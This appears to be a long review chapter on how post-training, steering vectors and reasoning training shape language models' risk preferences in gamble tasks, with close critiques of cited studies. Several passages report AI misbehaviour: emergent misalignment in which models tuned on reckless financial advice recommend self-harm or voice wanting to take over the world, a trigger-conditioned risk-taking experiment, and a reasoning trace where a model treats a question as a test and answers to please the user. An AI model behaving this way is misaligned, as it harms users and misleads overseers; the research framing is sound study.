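A bet of zero is hard to explain with a utility curve, even a very risk-averse one. Each dollar bet has an expected gain of 15.5 cents, and the risk hardly matters when the bet is very small, so an expected-utility agent with a smooth curve will bet at least a little, however large its ρ. Loss aversion can explain a bet of zero. An agent with a straight value curve and undistorted probabilities bets nothing once losses count more than 0.825/0.67, or about 1.23, times as much as gains. But such an agent should start betting when it takes on the role of a risk lover, and the fully tuned model did not.

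The alternative is that the tuning left the model with a stock answer to this kind of question. The Eckel-Grossman results also suggest this. The helpful-only, honest-only and fully tuned versions all averaged exactly 2.00, which means they chose option B in every run, and instructions made almost no difference to any of them. An agent with CRRA utility that prefers option B has a ρ between about 1.2 and 3.5 and would bet no more than about 50 cents in the Gneezy-Potters task, but the honest-only version bet $3.77. The HHH examples come in pairs of answers, so training may have taught the model to pick the second option on a list. This is a guess, but reversing the order of the six gambles would quickly test it.

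An earlier draft of the work contains some evidence that the fully tuned model still adjusted its choices in at least one task. Ouyang and colleagues gave Mistral past returns for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and for a Treasury note, and asked it to divide money between them. Before tuning, the model put 43 percent in stocks when shown returns from recessions and 54 percent when shown returns from other years. After tuning, the shares were 4 and 35 percent, so the tuned model responded to the figures more strongly than the original. If stocks returned less than the Treasury note in those recessions, as seems likely, a risk-neutral investor would also have avoided them, so the 4 percent could reflect attention to the numbers as much as aversion to loss.

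A second application has the same ambiguity. The researchers used the Mistral versions to read 9,348 transcripts of company earnings calls and judge whether each firm would raise or cut its capital spending. "Increase substantially" counted as 1 and "decrease substantially" as −1, with milder answers counted as 0.5 and −0.5. The average score was 0.124 before tuning, 0.050 for the harmless-only version, 0.009 for the honest-only version and 0.001 for the fully tuned one. On a set of 500 transcripts, scores fell towards zero in a similar way for all five models, whether the prompt told the model to act as an investor or as a manager.

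The researchers interpret this as excessive caution that could lead firms to invest too little. But the scoring gives zero both to "no change" and to "no information is provided", so a model that had learned from the honesty examples to say it lacked information would score close to zero without predicting anything bad. A uniform shift towards caution would also leave the firms in roughly the same order, but the scores before and after tuning were almost uncorrelated (correlations of 0.02 to 0.07, depending on the version). The tuning seems to have changed how Mistral interpreted or answered the question. Mistral was also forecasting what managers plan to do, not choosing between gambles.

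### Five models and one regression

To generalise beyond Mistral, the researchers related each model's change in risk-taking to its change in ethics. They measured ethics as the percentage of HHH questions on which a model picked the good answer. Averaging the three qualities gives these figures:

| Model | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 92% | −2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 90% | +11 |
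| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 65% | 85% | +20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53% | 90% | +37 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 51% | 98% | +47 |

The regression has the form

change in risk measure = a + b × change in ethics score

and b is negative for all four tasks. A gain of 10 points in ethics goes with a Gneezy-Potters bet that is $0.81 lower, a questionnaire score 0.45 lower, an Eckel-Grossman score 0.51 lower and a real-investment score 0.26 lower. The paper summarises this as a loss of 2 to 8 percent of risk appetite for every 10 percent gain in ethics, and calls the effect causal.

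Each model contributes up to 500 answers per task, but the ethics variable takes only five values, one for each model. More answers make each model's average more precise but don't increase the number of models being compared. The researchers adjust their standard errors for the grouping of answers by model, but the usual adjustment is unreliable with so few groups.

A more basic objection is that the researchers did not vary the amount of ethics training. All five models received the same 178 examples, so their gains in ethics differed because the models already differed. A model that any fine-tuning easily changes would show large changes in both its ethics and its answers about risk, even if the two were unrelated. GPT-4o hardly changed on either measure. That could be because OpenAI had already trained it to be ethical, as the researchers believe, or because 178 examples were too few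 to change a large model much.

The ethics scores are also hard to interpret. Mistral and Llama started at about 50 percent, which is what guessing gives on questions with two answers. A model with bad values would tend to choose the bad answers and score well below 50, so a score near 50 suggests that the model could not handle the format or always chose the answer in the same position. Much of the later gain may therefore come from practice with two-option questions.

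The other four models may have been tested on questions they had trained on, because their percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 58, 59 and 61, the full sizes of the three datasets. Some of their improvement could therefore be memorization, unless the researchers rotated the held-out questions so that each was tested on a model that had not trained on it.

### Whether the ethical content mattered

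The before-and-after comparisons show that this tuning changed Mistral's answers about risk, since the change is too large to be sampling noise. But the researchers report no control in which the same model received the same training on 178 neutral examples, such as cooking advice in the same format. Without one, the effect of the ethical content can't be separated from the effect of fine-tuning a small model on a tiny dataset.

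The researchers answer part of this objection with tests of general ability. If fine-tuning had just damaged the models, their other skills should have suffered too. IQ scores stayed fairly stable, falling from 83 to 79 percent for GPT-4o and from 29 to 25 percent for Mistral. Other scores changed much more. Mistral fell from 70 to 17 percent on judging the sentiment of a text, from 33 to 10 percent on riddles and from 30 percent to zero on self-awareness. Llama rose from 31 to 47 percent in arithmetic.

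The paper suggests that Mistral's drop in sentiment may have made it more pessimistic as well as more cautious. The way the test is scored could also explain the drop. A model gets five attempts at each question and passes if any is right. If a model gives varied answers and each attempt has a 21 percent chance of being right, it will pass about 70 percent of the questions. If tuning makes the same model repeat one answer five times, it will pass only about 21 percent, although it is no worse at judging sentiment. That comes close to the observed fall. However, repeated answers cannot fully explain the tuned model's results, because Mistral's commonsense score stayed at 69 percent.

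Another objection is that some of the harmlessness examples contain the word "risk", and a model might learn from them that risk is bad. The researchers point out that the models tuned on the helpful and honest examples changed too, although those examples do not contain the word. The word alone therefore cannot explain the change, but a careful tone in the answers could still teach a model that risk is bad.

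The two drafts of the paper also report different results for models tuned on only one kind of example. In 2024, Ouyang and colleagues found that the harmless-only and helpful-only models overwhelmingly called themselves risk-neutral. In the 2025 version, both called themselves risk-averse every time. The drafts worded the question differently, so both results could be right, but if so, the effect of a single kind of example depends heavily on the prompt. The result for tuning on all three kinds together is more reliable. The fully tuned model called itself risk-averse in about 98 percent of answers in 2024, and it bet $1.82 on the older even-chance gamble, compared with $6.98 before tuning.

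It is also unclear which model the Mistral experiment started from. The 2025 version names Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, while the 2024 draft names a model optimised by OpenPipe, a fine-tuning platform. Both report the same ethics scores before tuning, including 47.37 percent for honesty, so one of the names may be wrong. The papers call the starting model a "base model", but both candidates had already been post-trained, so the experiment measures the effect of a little further tuning. Developers use far more data in post-training; the experiments by Tice and colleagues, for instance, used more than two million conversations.

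### Safety rankings

The researchers had turned to fine-tuning because of a correlation in their survey. They compared each model's rank in risk-taking with its rank on a public safety leaderboard run by the company Enkrypt AI. More cautious models tended to rank as safer, with an R² of 0.091 for the questionnaire and 0.084 for real investment.

Those values correspond to correlations of about 0.3, so caution on these tasks accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in safety rank. A correlation of 0.3 would just reach statistical significance if the comparison included all 50 models, but not if it included only 30. The models also differ in size, age and developer, any of which could affect both rankings. A model that habitually declines to answer might get both a good safety rank and a low score for risk-taking.

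The paper's example is OpenAI's progress from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, which ranks as safer and which the researchers describe as more risk-averse. GPT-4 Turbo is more cautious on the questionnaire and the Eckel-Grossman task, and slightly more cautious in real investment. But it bets more in the Gneezy-Potters task ($4.87 against $3.86), and its self-description is always risk-neutral, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo's is mostly risk-averse.

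Three models in the survey can be compared more closely because they are all versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. One is Meta's original. Another, with the suffix RR, is from the company Gray Swan AI, and its safety training disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The third, MopeyMule, is a hobbyist's edit that gives the model a gloomy, listless tone and has no ethical purpose.

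| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Questionnaire | Gneezy-Potters bet | Eckel-Grossman | Real investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original | 7.02 | $4.26 | 4.98 | 6.76 |
| RR (extra safety training) | 7.00 | $4.16 | 5.00 | 7.05 |
| MopeyMule (gloomy tone) | 4.55 | $0.66 | 5.13 | 1.93 |

The extra safety training made almost no difference to risk-taking, whereas the gloomy tone, which involved no training in ethics, sharply lowered three of the four measures. In real investment, the drop was about twice as large as Mistral's after full HHH tuning. The survey does not discuss this contrast, and one model of each kind is too few for a firm conclusion. Gray Swan's method also includes a term that preserves ordinary behaviour, which most safety tuning lacks, so its result may not apply to safety tuning in general.

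### How caution could spread

Safety tuning could affect gambles through refusals. Fine-tuning changes parameters that a model uses for all its answers, so training it to decline some requests makes it more likely to decline others. When the question is how much to invest, the counterpart to refusing is investing nothing. After HHH tuning, the models refused more often to name a risk level, which is partly why the researchers raised the number of runs from 100 to 500. Even so, 369 of the 2,500 Gneezy-Potters answers are missing from the regression. None are missing from the Eckel-Grossman task, where the model only has to name a letter.

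However, refusals do not seem to be the main cause. If they were, the harmless-only version should have become the most cautious, because its examples are the ones that teach a model to refuse. Instead, it was the most responsive to instructions and the closest to the original model on the questionnaire and the Eckel-Grossman task. Hedging is a more plausible explanation than refusal for the honest-only version's near-zero forecasts.

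Tuning could also change which character a model adopts by default. In the earlier example, the financial adviser gambles 20 percent of the time and the trader 80 percent, so a model that starts with equal weights on the two gambles half the time. If training on polite, careful answers raises the adviser's weight to 90 percent, gambling falls to 26 percent, even though none of the training data is about money. The trader is still available, so prompting the model to act as a bold investor should bring the old behaviour back. The instruction-tuned models of Wang and colleagues behaved this way, as did the harmless-only Mistral, but the fully tuned Mistral did not, at least when it had to place a bet.

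Some apparent caution may also arise because tuning makes a model's answers less varied. Suppose a base model takes the sure amount 55 percent of the time when two options have equal expected value. If tuning multiplies the log-odds of that choice by ten, from 0.2 to 2, the model takes the sure amount 88 percent of the time. An experimenter would report a large increase in risk aversion, although the model already favored the sure amount before tuning. HHH tuning did narrow Mistral's answers. The standard deviation of its bets fell from $2.63 to $0.22, and its Eckel-Grossman choices stopped varying.

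But narrowing alone makes a model settle on the answer it already gave most often, and Mistral's most common answer before tuning was not option B. If it had been, the average score before tuning could have been at most 4.33, even with all the other choices split between the two boldest gambles, and it was 4.50. Some of the shift in that task must therefore be a change in which option the model chose most often, whatever caused it.

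Preference optimisation adds the tastes of the people, or the models, that judge the answers. A mild taste can have a strong effect. In RLHF with a penalty for drifting, and in DPO, the ideal result of training is

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ)

where r(y) is the reward that the judgements imply for answer y, and p_ref and τ have the same meaning as in the DPO loss. If judges prefer cautious advice in 60 percent of comparisons, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With τ at 0.1, a common setting, training multiplies the odds of cautious advice by exp(4.1), or about 58. A model that was evenly split at the start would end up giving cautious advice 98 percent of the time. Actual training usually stops short of this ideal, but the calculation shows how judges with only slightly different tastes could produce models with very different defaults.

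Ouyang and colleagues similarly suggest in their 2024 draft that the reward function in alignment training may favour low-risk answers. That may be true of commercial models, but it cannot explain their own result, because they used supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward function, and their experiment had no judges. Testing the idea would require judgements of answers about money or gambles, and models trained with and without those judgements.

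## Training a model directly on risky choices

HHH tuning was meant to make Mistral more ethical, but it also changed the model's answers about risk. Other researchers have trained models directly on risky choices to give them a chosen attitude to risk. They mostly succeed, often with a few thousand examples or fewer. Results vary much more in how far the new attitude extends beyond the training task.

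### Choices from a target utility function

Wang, Li and Chen started from a utility function and generated the choices an agent with that function would make. They wrote two sets of 10,000 lottery questions with random prizes and probabilities. In one example, option A pays $500 with a 60 percent chance and otherwise $200, while option B pays $1,000 with a 30 percent chance and otherwise $50. An agent with logarithmic utility values A at about $347 and B at about $123, so it prefers A. An agent with a ρ of −5 values them at about $459 and $818, so it prefers B. The researchers then drew each label, A or B, at random, with probabilities given by the logit choice rule.

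The researchers used six targets. Three were CRRA functions, and one was the prospect-theory value function with a reference point of $500, so that a prize of $300 counted as a loss of $200. The other two had constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax)) / a

Under CARA, adding $100 to every payoff adds exactly $100 to the certainty equivalent. The researchers measured x in units of $250. In these units, an agent with a = 0.1 is almost risk-neutral, with a risk premium of about 50 cents on the gamble between $50 and $150, while a = 2 gives a premium of nearly $10.

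They trained six models on each target, once with SFT and once with DPO. The labelled letter was the answer to imitate in SFT and the preferred answer in DPO. With one-letter answers, the two losses are closely related. Let d be the model's log-odds of the labelled letter against the other, and d_ref the same quantity for the frozen starting model. If the two letters take all the probability, the losses are:

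SFT: −log σ(d)

DPO: −log σ(τ(d − d_ref))

After an ideal SFT run, the model chooses each option as often as the target does. DPO on the same labels with τ below 1 exaggerates the target's preferences, just as it would exaggerate those of mildly cautious judges.

The table shows how often the tuned Llama 3.1 8B models matched the label on new questions. The ceiling is the score of the target function, which misses some labels because they include random choices.

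| Target | Base, SFT | Base, DPO | Instruction-tuned, SFT | Instruction-tuned, DPO | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA, ρ = 1 | 80.1% | 92.3% | 83.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| CRRA, ρ = 0.71 | 82.4% | 91.7% | 83.5% | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| CRRA, ρ = −5 | 75.0% | 97.6% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| CARA, a = 0.1 | 60.4% | 88.2% | 73.0% | 92.1% | 98.7% |
| CARA, a = 2 | 66.4% | 88.6% | 68.0% | 90.9% | 98.6% |
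| Prospect theory | 79.6% | 89.1% | 85.2% | 92.6% | 94.7% |

DPO did better than SFT in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. The comparison may be uneven because, according to the paper's appendix, the preferred answer in DPO was always the option with the higher utility, whereas the SFT labels came from the random draw. With DPO, the base model learned almost as well as the instruction-tuned one, so a model can acquire a risk profile without instruction tuning first.

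Showing a model the target's choices in the prompt, without training it, did not work. The researchers included up to 40 labelled questions and told the model to follow the risk attitude behind them, but accuracy did not improve as they added examples. *LLM economicus?* (2024) had similarly found that plain instructions did not reliably make GPT-4 more risk-seeking or risk-averse. Prompts that described an investor had worked better, at least on the questionnaire.

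### Beyond the training format

Matching the target on 98 percent of lottery questions does not mean that the model has learned the target's utility function. When the questions offered four lotteries instead of two, the instruction-tuned Llama's score on the risk-seeking target fell to 82.6 percent, although the ceiling was still 99.6 percent. That is far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, but a small change in format had considerably reduced the model's accuracy.

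The 13-item questionnaire on financial risk tolerance is a harder test. These are the total scores before and after DPO on the three CRRA targets:

| Model | Before | ρ = −5 | ρ = 0.71 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.76 | 30.92 | 26.28 | 26.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.64 | 28.92 | 25.20 | 24.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.92 | 29.56 | 26.66 | 26.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.72 | 28.14 | 23.56 | 22.46 |

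Risk-seeking training raised every score by only 3 to 5 points, whereas telling the untuned instruction models to act as an aggressive investor had raised their scores by 17 and 22 points. One item on the questionnaire offers $1,000 for sure or several gambles, the riskiest being a 5 percent chance of $100,000. An agent with a ρ of −5 would value that gamble at about $60,700 and take it, so a model that applied this utility function everywhere should have scored much higher. The two cautious targets produced nearly the same totals, so the models probably did not learn the difference between a ρ of 0.71 and a ρ of 1.

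Wang, Li and Chen also gave tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B the DOSPERT questionnaire, which asks how likely someone is to do 30 risky things and how risky each one seems. The version trained on a ρ of −5 was the most willing to take financial risks, such as betting a day's income at the horse races. The versions differed much less on health, social, ethical and recreational risks, probably because the training questions were all about money. The ρ = −5 version also rated the activities as least risky, even though its training had rewarded only choices.

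Training on statements about risk has a different weakness, in that it can shift a model's answers slightly while leaving its default attitude in place. Liu and colleagues found that personas had almost no effect on two models' gambles and tried to correct this with DPO. For each fictional person, the preferred answer was a statement that suited the person's attitude, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles," and the rejected answer was one that did not. After training, Llama 3 8B's loss-aversion coefficient (λ) fell from 0.42 to 0.16 when it played people who like risk, and rose from 0.32 to 0.55 when it played cautious ones. But the exponent for gains moved by less than 0.01 in both cases, and even the cautious characters gave losses less weight than gains.

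Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, compared training on choices with training on a description of a character. They wanted an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, which values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. Their motive was safety, since an AI with bad goals might accept a modest payment for cooperating if it disliked gambling on something bigger. They wrote a "constitution" of first-person statements about risk and included it in the prompt for one copy of a model. A second copy answered open-ended questions without the constitution, and they trained it to bring its word probabilities closer to the first copy's. None of the training questions used the test's format, which was a menu of options with numerical probabilities.

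All four models followed the constitution easily when it was in the prompt. After training, the two Gemma models nearly matched their prompted copies on the main test, while the two Qwen models improved early and then levelled off. The constitutions and the method were the same, so the gap must come from differences between the models that existed before this training.

The models trained directly on choices learned to pick risk-averse options from a menu. When the researchers asked them to allocate a budget freely instead, they often reused the wording of their training answers and put the whole budget into the gamble. Character training could also miss its target, as when the larger Gemma model turned down every favourable gamble in a test near the point of indifference. Character training also made all four models favour immediate rewards more, although it was meant to change their attitudes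 to risk.

### Risky advice

Training a model on subtly reckless financial advice can cause emergent misalignment, where the model gives harmful or hostile answers to questions on unrelated subjects, such as recommending self-harm or saying that it wants to take over the world. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset of this kind, with 6,000 financial questions and answers that recommend investing emergency savings in volatile assets or borrowing to speculate.

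In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a rate of 34.5 percent for a finance-tuned model on questions outside its training domain. Models tuned on medical and sports data reached about 27 percent in the same test, so the effect does not require financial data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found broad misalignment after training on incorrect advice in several fields, and slightly more when the errors were subtle.

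These rates do not measure risk preferences, because they count harmful answers rather than choices between gambles. They are relevant here because a developer could unintentionally change a model's general behaviour by training it on data from one small field. The effect spread much more widely than the effect of training on lottery questions, which showed limited transfer. This may be because a written reply reveals much more about the kind of adviser giving it than the letter A or B does, but no experiment described here tests this.

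The rest of the training data also matters. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed each of three kinds of bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat and trained two models on each mixture. Only Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice became clearly misaligned, at 18 percent (plus or minus 8). Commercial post-training data is highly varied, so a small amount of reckless advice may have less effect there than in an experiment that uses nothing else.

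### Models that describe their own training

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models to consistently choose either risky or safe options, then asked the models about themselves. The training scenarios never labelled either option as risky. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to take risks still answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries.

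In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 9B Instruct. They asked the fine-tuned model whether it preferred risk or safety, how they had trained it to choose between lotteries, and where it fell on a scale from 0 (risk-averse) to 100 (risk-seeking). All of its answers were consistent with its training.

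This is surprising, since self-descriptions are a poor guide to the choices of many released models. The explanation may lie in how little the training changed. Bozoukov and colleagues got the same perfect score when they trained only a rank-1 adapter in one layer. Such an adapter leaves the original parameters alone and adds this term to a layer's output:

s × b × (a · x)

Here x is the input to the layer, a and b are learned lists of numbers, and s is a constant. The adapter can only add a multiple of b, whatever the input. It has about 18,000 trainable parameters, in a model with 9 billion parameters.

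In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what adapters of this kind add to Gemma 3 12B after risk training. The additions pointed along nearly the same line in a training example and in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The training had in effect produced a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations (its internal calculations) to change its behaviour. The words most closely associated with the vector for safe choices included "cautious" and "lowering", but also "clarinet". When the researchers trained a steering vector from scratch, the model described itself at least as accurately as it did with an adapter.

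A simple explanation of the self-descriptions is that training pushes the model towards the concept of risk in every context. The model would then pick the risky lottery and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without examining itself at all. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues instead that the models must have used privileged access to their own internals.

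Another experiment by Wang, Engels and colleagues fits the simpler account better. They trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples but did poorly when asked whether they had such a trigger. A model that could inspect its own behaviour might have answered correctly, but one that had acquired only a general push towards risk would have no basis for the answer.

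The push also seems specific to gambles. Bozoukov and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code, which is risky in a different sense. The directions for risky gambles and insecure code were almost unrelated, and adding one rarely produced the self-description associated with the other.

### Changing choices without training

Researchers can also find a direction for risk in a model that has had no special training on gambles. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, who had earlier built Arithmetic-GPT, derived one from the choices of Gemma 2 9B Instruct.

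First they mapped the model's preferences. The model chose between two gambles, each with its own chances of paying $0, $50 or $100. The chosen gamble stayed, a random new one replaced the other, and the model chose again, 3,000 times in all. If the choices follow the logit rule, the sequence visits each gamble in proportion to exp(βU), so the frequency of visits shows how much the model likes it. Next, the researchers asked the model how appealing each gamble was and recorded its activations. A regression found the weights on the activations that best predicted the preference map, and those weights became the steering vector v. To steer the model, they replaced its activations h at one layer with

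h + c × v

where c ranged from −900 to 900.

They tested the vector on four choices, including an 80 percent chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and the same choice with losses. Positive values of c made the model more likely to gamble, and negative values made it less likely. The vector also changed how dangerous the model rated 150 everyday activities, and what it wrote about them. When c was positive, the model called stealing a cable television connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. A vector based on the difference between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety" had little effect on choices.

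The vector may represent how attractive a gamble seems as much as the model's attitude to uncertainty, because the map records everything that makes a gamble attractive to the model. Even a risk-neutral agent prefers a 90 percent chance of $100 to a 10 percent chance. The researchers also picked the best layer for each vector by its effect on the same four choices, which makes the reported effects look larger than they would on new choices. The best layer for changing choices was near the output, and the best for changing danger ratings was much earlier, so one vector may be acting on more than one process.

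Information inside a model does not always affect its choices. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes gains and losses that are final from those that exist only on paper. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after a realised one. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that separated the two cases, even in new prompts. But adding this direction to the activations left the median wager unchanged, and the average wager rose slightly whether they added or subtracted it.

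Walsh and Barkett's smaller model and different concept could explain why their result differs from Zhu and colleagues'. The difference could also arise because Walsh and Barkett derived their vector from differences between prompts, as Zhu and colleagues did for the word-based vector that hardly worked. Zhu and colleagues derived the vectors that changed choices from the model's own evaluations of gambles.

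### Sufficient causes and actual causes

Wang, Li and Chen could make the same Llama model cautious or extremely risk-seeking by changing only the utility function used to label its training data. Post-training is therefore enough to determine how a model chooses between lotteries, at least in the format it was trained on. Because this is easy to do, a model could also plausibly acquire a risk attitude by accident, from a consistent leaning in its developer's data.

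Post-training can shape a model's attitude to risk, but this does not show that it caused the risk profiles of released models. To establish that for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, one would need to know that the post-training data favored a particular attitude to risk, and that the model would have chosen differently without that data. Outsiders don't know either of these things. Pretraining may also be sufficient, given how strongly Tice and colleagues changed other choices with about 1 percent of extra documents.

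Successful tuning may also depend on what a model has already learned. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the model has a general representation of risk before tuning, and that training only finds it and pushes the model along it. That would explain why about 18,000 numbers are enough. The representation could come from pretraining, but Google's post-training could also have shaped it, because Zhu and colleagues and Bozoukov and colleagues worked with instruction-tuned models.

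If the suggestion is right, pretraining might supply the concept of risk and post-training the tendency to seek or avoid it. Two models could then share the concept but make different choices because their developers post-trained them differently. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* similarly hypothesizes that risk preferences emerge from both human accounts of decisions and fine-tuning on human feedback.

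## Training for reasoning

Ge and colleagues compared 20 models and concluded that training on mathematics problems is the main difference between models that almost always pick the gamble with the higher expected value and models that often don't. Developers don't usually intend this training to change a model's attitude to risk. The study offers good evidence that reasoning models choose more consistently, but much weaker evidence about the shape of the models' utility curves.

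### From solving problems to choosing gambles

The simplest way reasoning training could affect a model's choices between gambles is through practice. A model that has worked through many probability problems should make fewer mistakes when it compares expected values. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that must reply with one letter has to do the whole calculation before it produces that letter, whereas one that writes "0.33 × 100 = 33" can use the result in its next step.

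The reward may also change how a model interprets the question. Each training problem has a single correct answer, so the model may treat "Which do you prefer?" as another such problem, with the higher expected value as the obvious solution. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) includes a reasoning trace (the text a model writes before its reply) that is consistent with this idea. Offered $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B wrote that it had no preferences, that the question was probably a test, and that the user might expect the larger amount. It decided to answer "Indifferent", then chose the $30. The trace also shows that a model's written reasoning may not match its choice.

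Maximising expected reward does not by itself make a model risk-neutral about money, because the reward is a score for the answer. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model is correct with probability p. For any utility function u over rewards, the expected utility is

u(0) + p × [u(1) − u(0)]

Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A learner with utility function u that answers correctly with probability p then has expected utility p·u(1) + (1 − p)·u(0). As long as u(1) is greater than u(0), this rises with p whatever the shape of u. Risk-averse and risk-seeking learners would both try to be correct as often as possible, so the objective favours neither attitude to risk, even when the risk concerns reward itself. Its effect on choices about money depends on which answers to the training problems are marked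 correct.

### Two groups of models

Ge and colleagues built their experiment from three pairs of gambles:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair of gambles also appeared as losses, which reverses the better choice. The prompts gave either the odds or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. The researchers varied the order of the options and asked for a letter alone, or a letter with either a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. This gave 324 questions, and every model answered each one ten times. The researchers also gave the gambles to 360 people in the United States.

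The 20 models were seven frontier models, seven open models and six intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3. The choices of the three frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a payoff maximiser, while the correlations for the four conversational frontier models were all below 0.5. If a model always gives the same answer to a question and chooses the two gambles in a pair equally often, a correlation of 0.5 means it picks the better option 75 percent of the time, and 0.86 means 93 percent.

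Models in the same group also made similar choices, with correlations above 0.8, while correlations between the groups were mostly 0.6 or lower. The division remained when the prompt was reworded. Neither group's choices closely matched those of people, and the highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The order of the options and whether the question was about gains or losses hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational models. Position bias could therefore account for part of the conversational models' low correlation with the payoff maximiser.

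### Consistency and the shape of the curve

The fits to choices with stated odds gave these values:

| Model | Type | Exponent of value function | β, gains | β, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | reasoning | 0.87 | 1,000 | 802 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.86 | 832 | 711 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 0.81 | 815 | 857 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | conversational | 0.89 | 221 | 244 |
| GPT-4.1 | conversational | 0.79 | 205 | 0.01 |
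| DeepSeek-Chat | conversational | 0.86 | 181 | 149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | conversational | 0.93 | 27 | 42 |
| Human participants | | 0.87 | 96 | 0.01 |

The exponents of the two groups overlap, but the reasoning models have much higher choice consistency (β).

The exponents are too imprecise for the overlap to show that both groups value money the same way. If a model does not distort probabilities, any exponent between about 0.73 and 1.24 leads to the payoff-maximising choice in all three pairs. Within that range, the $50-or-$150 gamble from the first section could be worth from about $96 to $103.

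The exponent of 1.33 for Olmo 3's reasoning versions may be a by-product of the upper limit of 1,000 on β. Suppose the software rescales payoffs so that the largest in each pair is 1, as the near-perfect fits seem to require. The options in pair 1 are then so close that, even at the maximum β, the formula predicts a risk-neutral agent will choose the better one only 97 percent of the time. An exponent of 1.33, with Olmo's fitted probability weights, widens the gap and raises the prediction to 99.6 percent. If a model always makes the payoff-maximising choice, a curved value function therefore fits it better than a straight one, even if the model is exactly risk-neutral. GPT-5.1's exponent also changes from 0.87 to 1.33 under the more usual version of prospect theory.

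The difference in consistency is more credible because it does not depend on the fitted curve. The reasoning models' raw choices change much less with order and framing.

### Paired models, payoff lists and explanations

Comparing models from different developers cannot isolate reasoning training, so Ge and colleagues also compared open models from the same family:

| Model | β with stated odds (gains / losses) | β with payoff lists (gains / losses) |
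|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 57 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B Instruct | 1,000 / 403 | 7 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 56 / 0.01 | 17 / 2.84 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 726 / 1,000 | 668 / 585 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |

When the odds are stated, the reasoning model in every pair is far more consistent, and its choices are closer to those of a payoff maximiser. Size cannot explain the difference, because the models in each pair have about the same number of parameters, but other parts of their training may also differ.

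The effect does not always carry over to lists of payoffs. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5 is highly consistent when the prompt gives it probabilities, but it loses nearly all of that consistency when it has to work from a list. Practice at solving stated problems may not teach a model to set up the calculation itself. The other two reasoning models kept a high β with lists, but most open reasoning models still moved well away from payoff maximisation. A high β in that setting means that a model reliably follows its fitted curve, which does not necessarily lead it to choose the option with the higher average payoff.

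All seven frontier models also moved away from the payoff maximiser when given lists of payoffs. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. The human participants, by contrast, moved closer to the payoff maximiser. The length of the lists does not seem to explain the models' shift, because many models came closer to payoff maximisation with 100 payoffs than with 20.

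Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the payoff maximiser, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of that shift. The prompts may be partly responsible, since they asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation. If a model writes the letter first, the mathematics comes too late to help it choose. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it. The requests had little effect on more than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because these models had already done their reasoning.

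### The stages of Olmo 3

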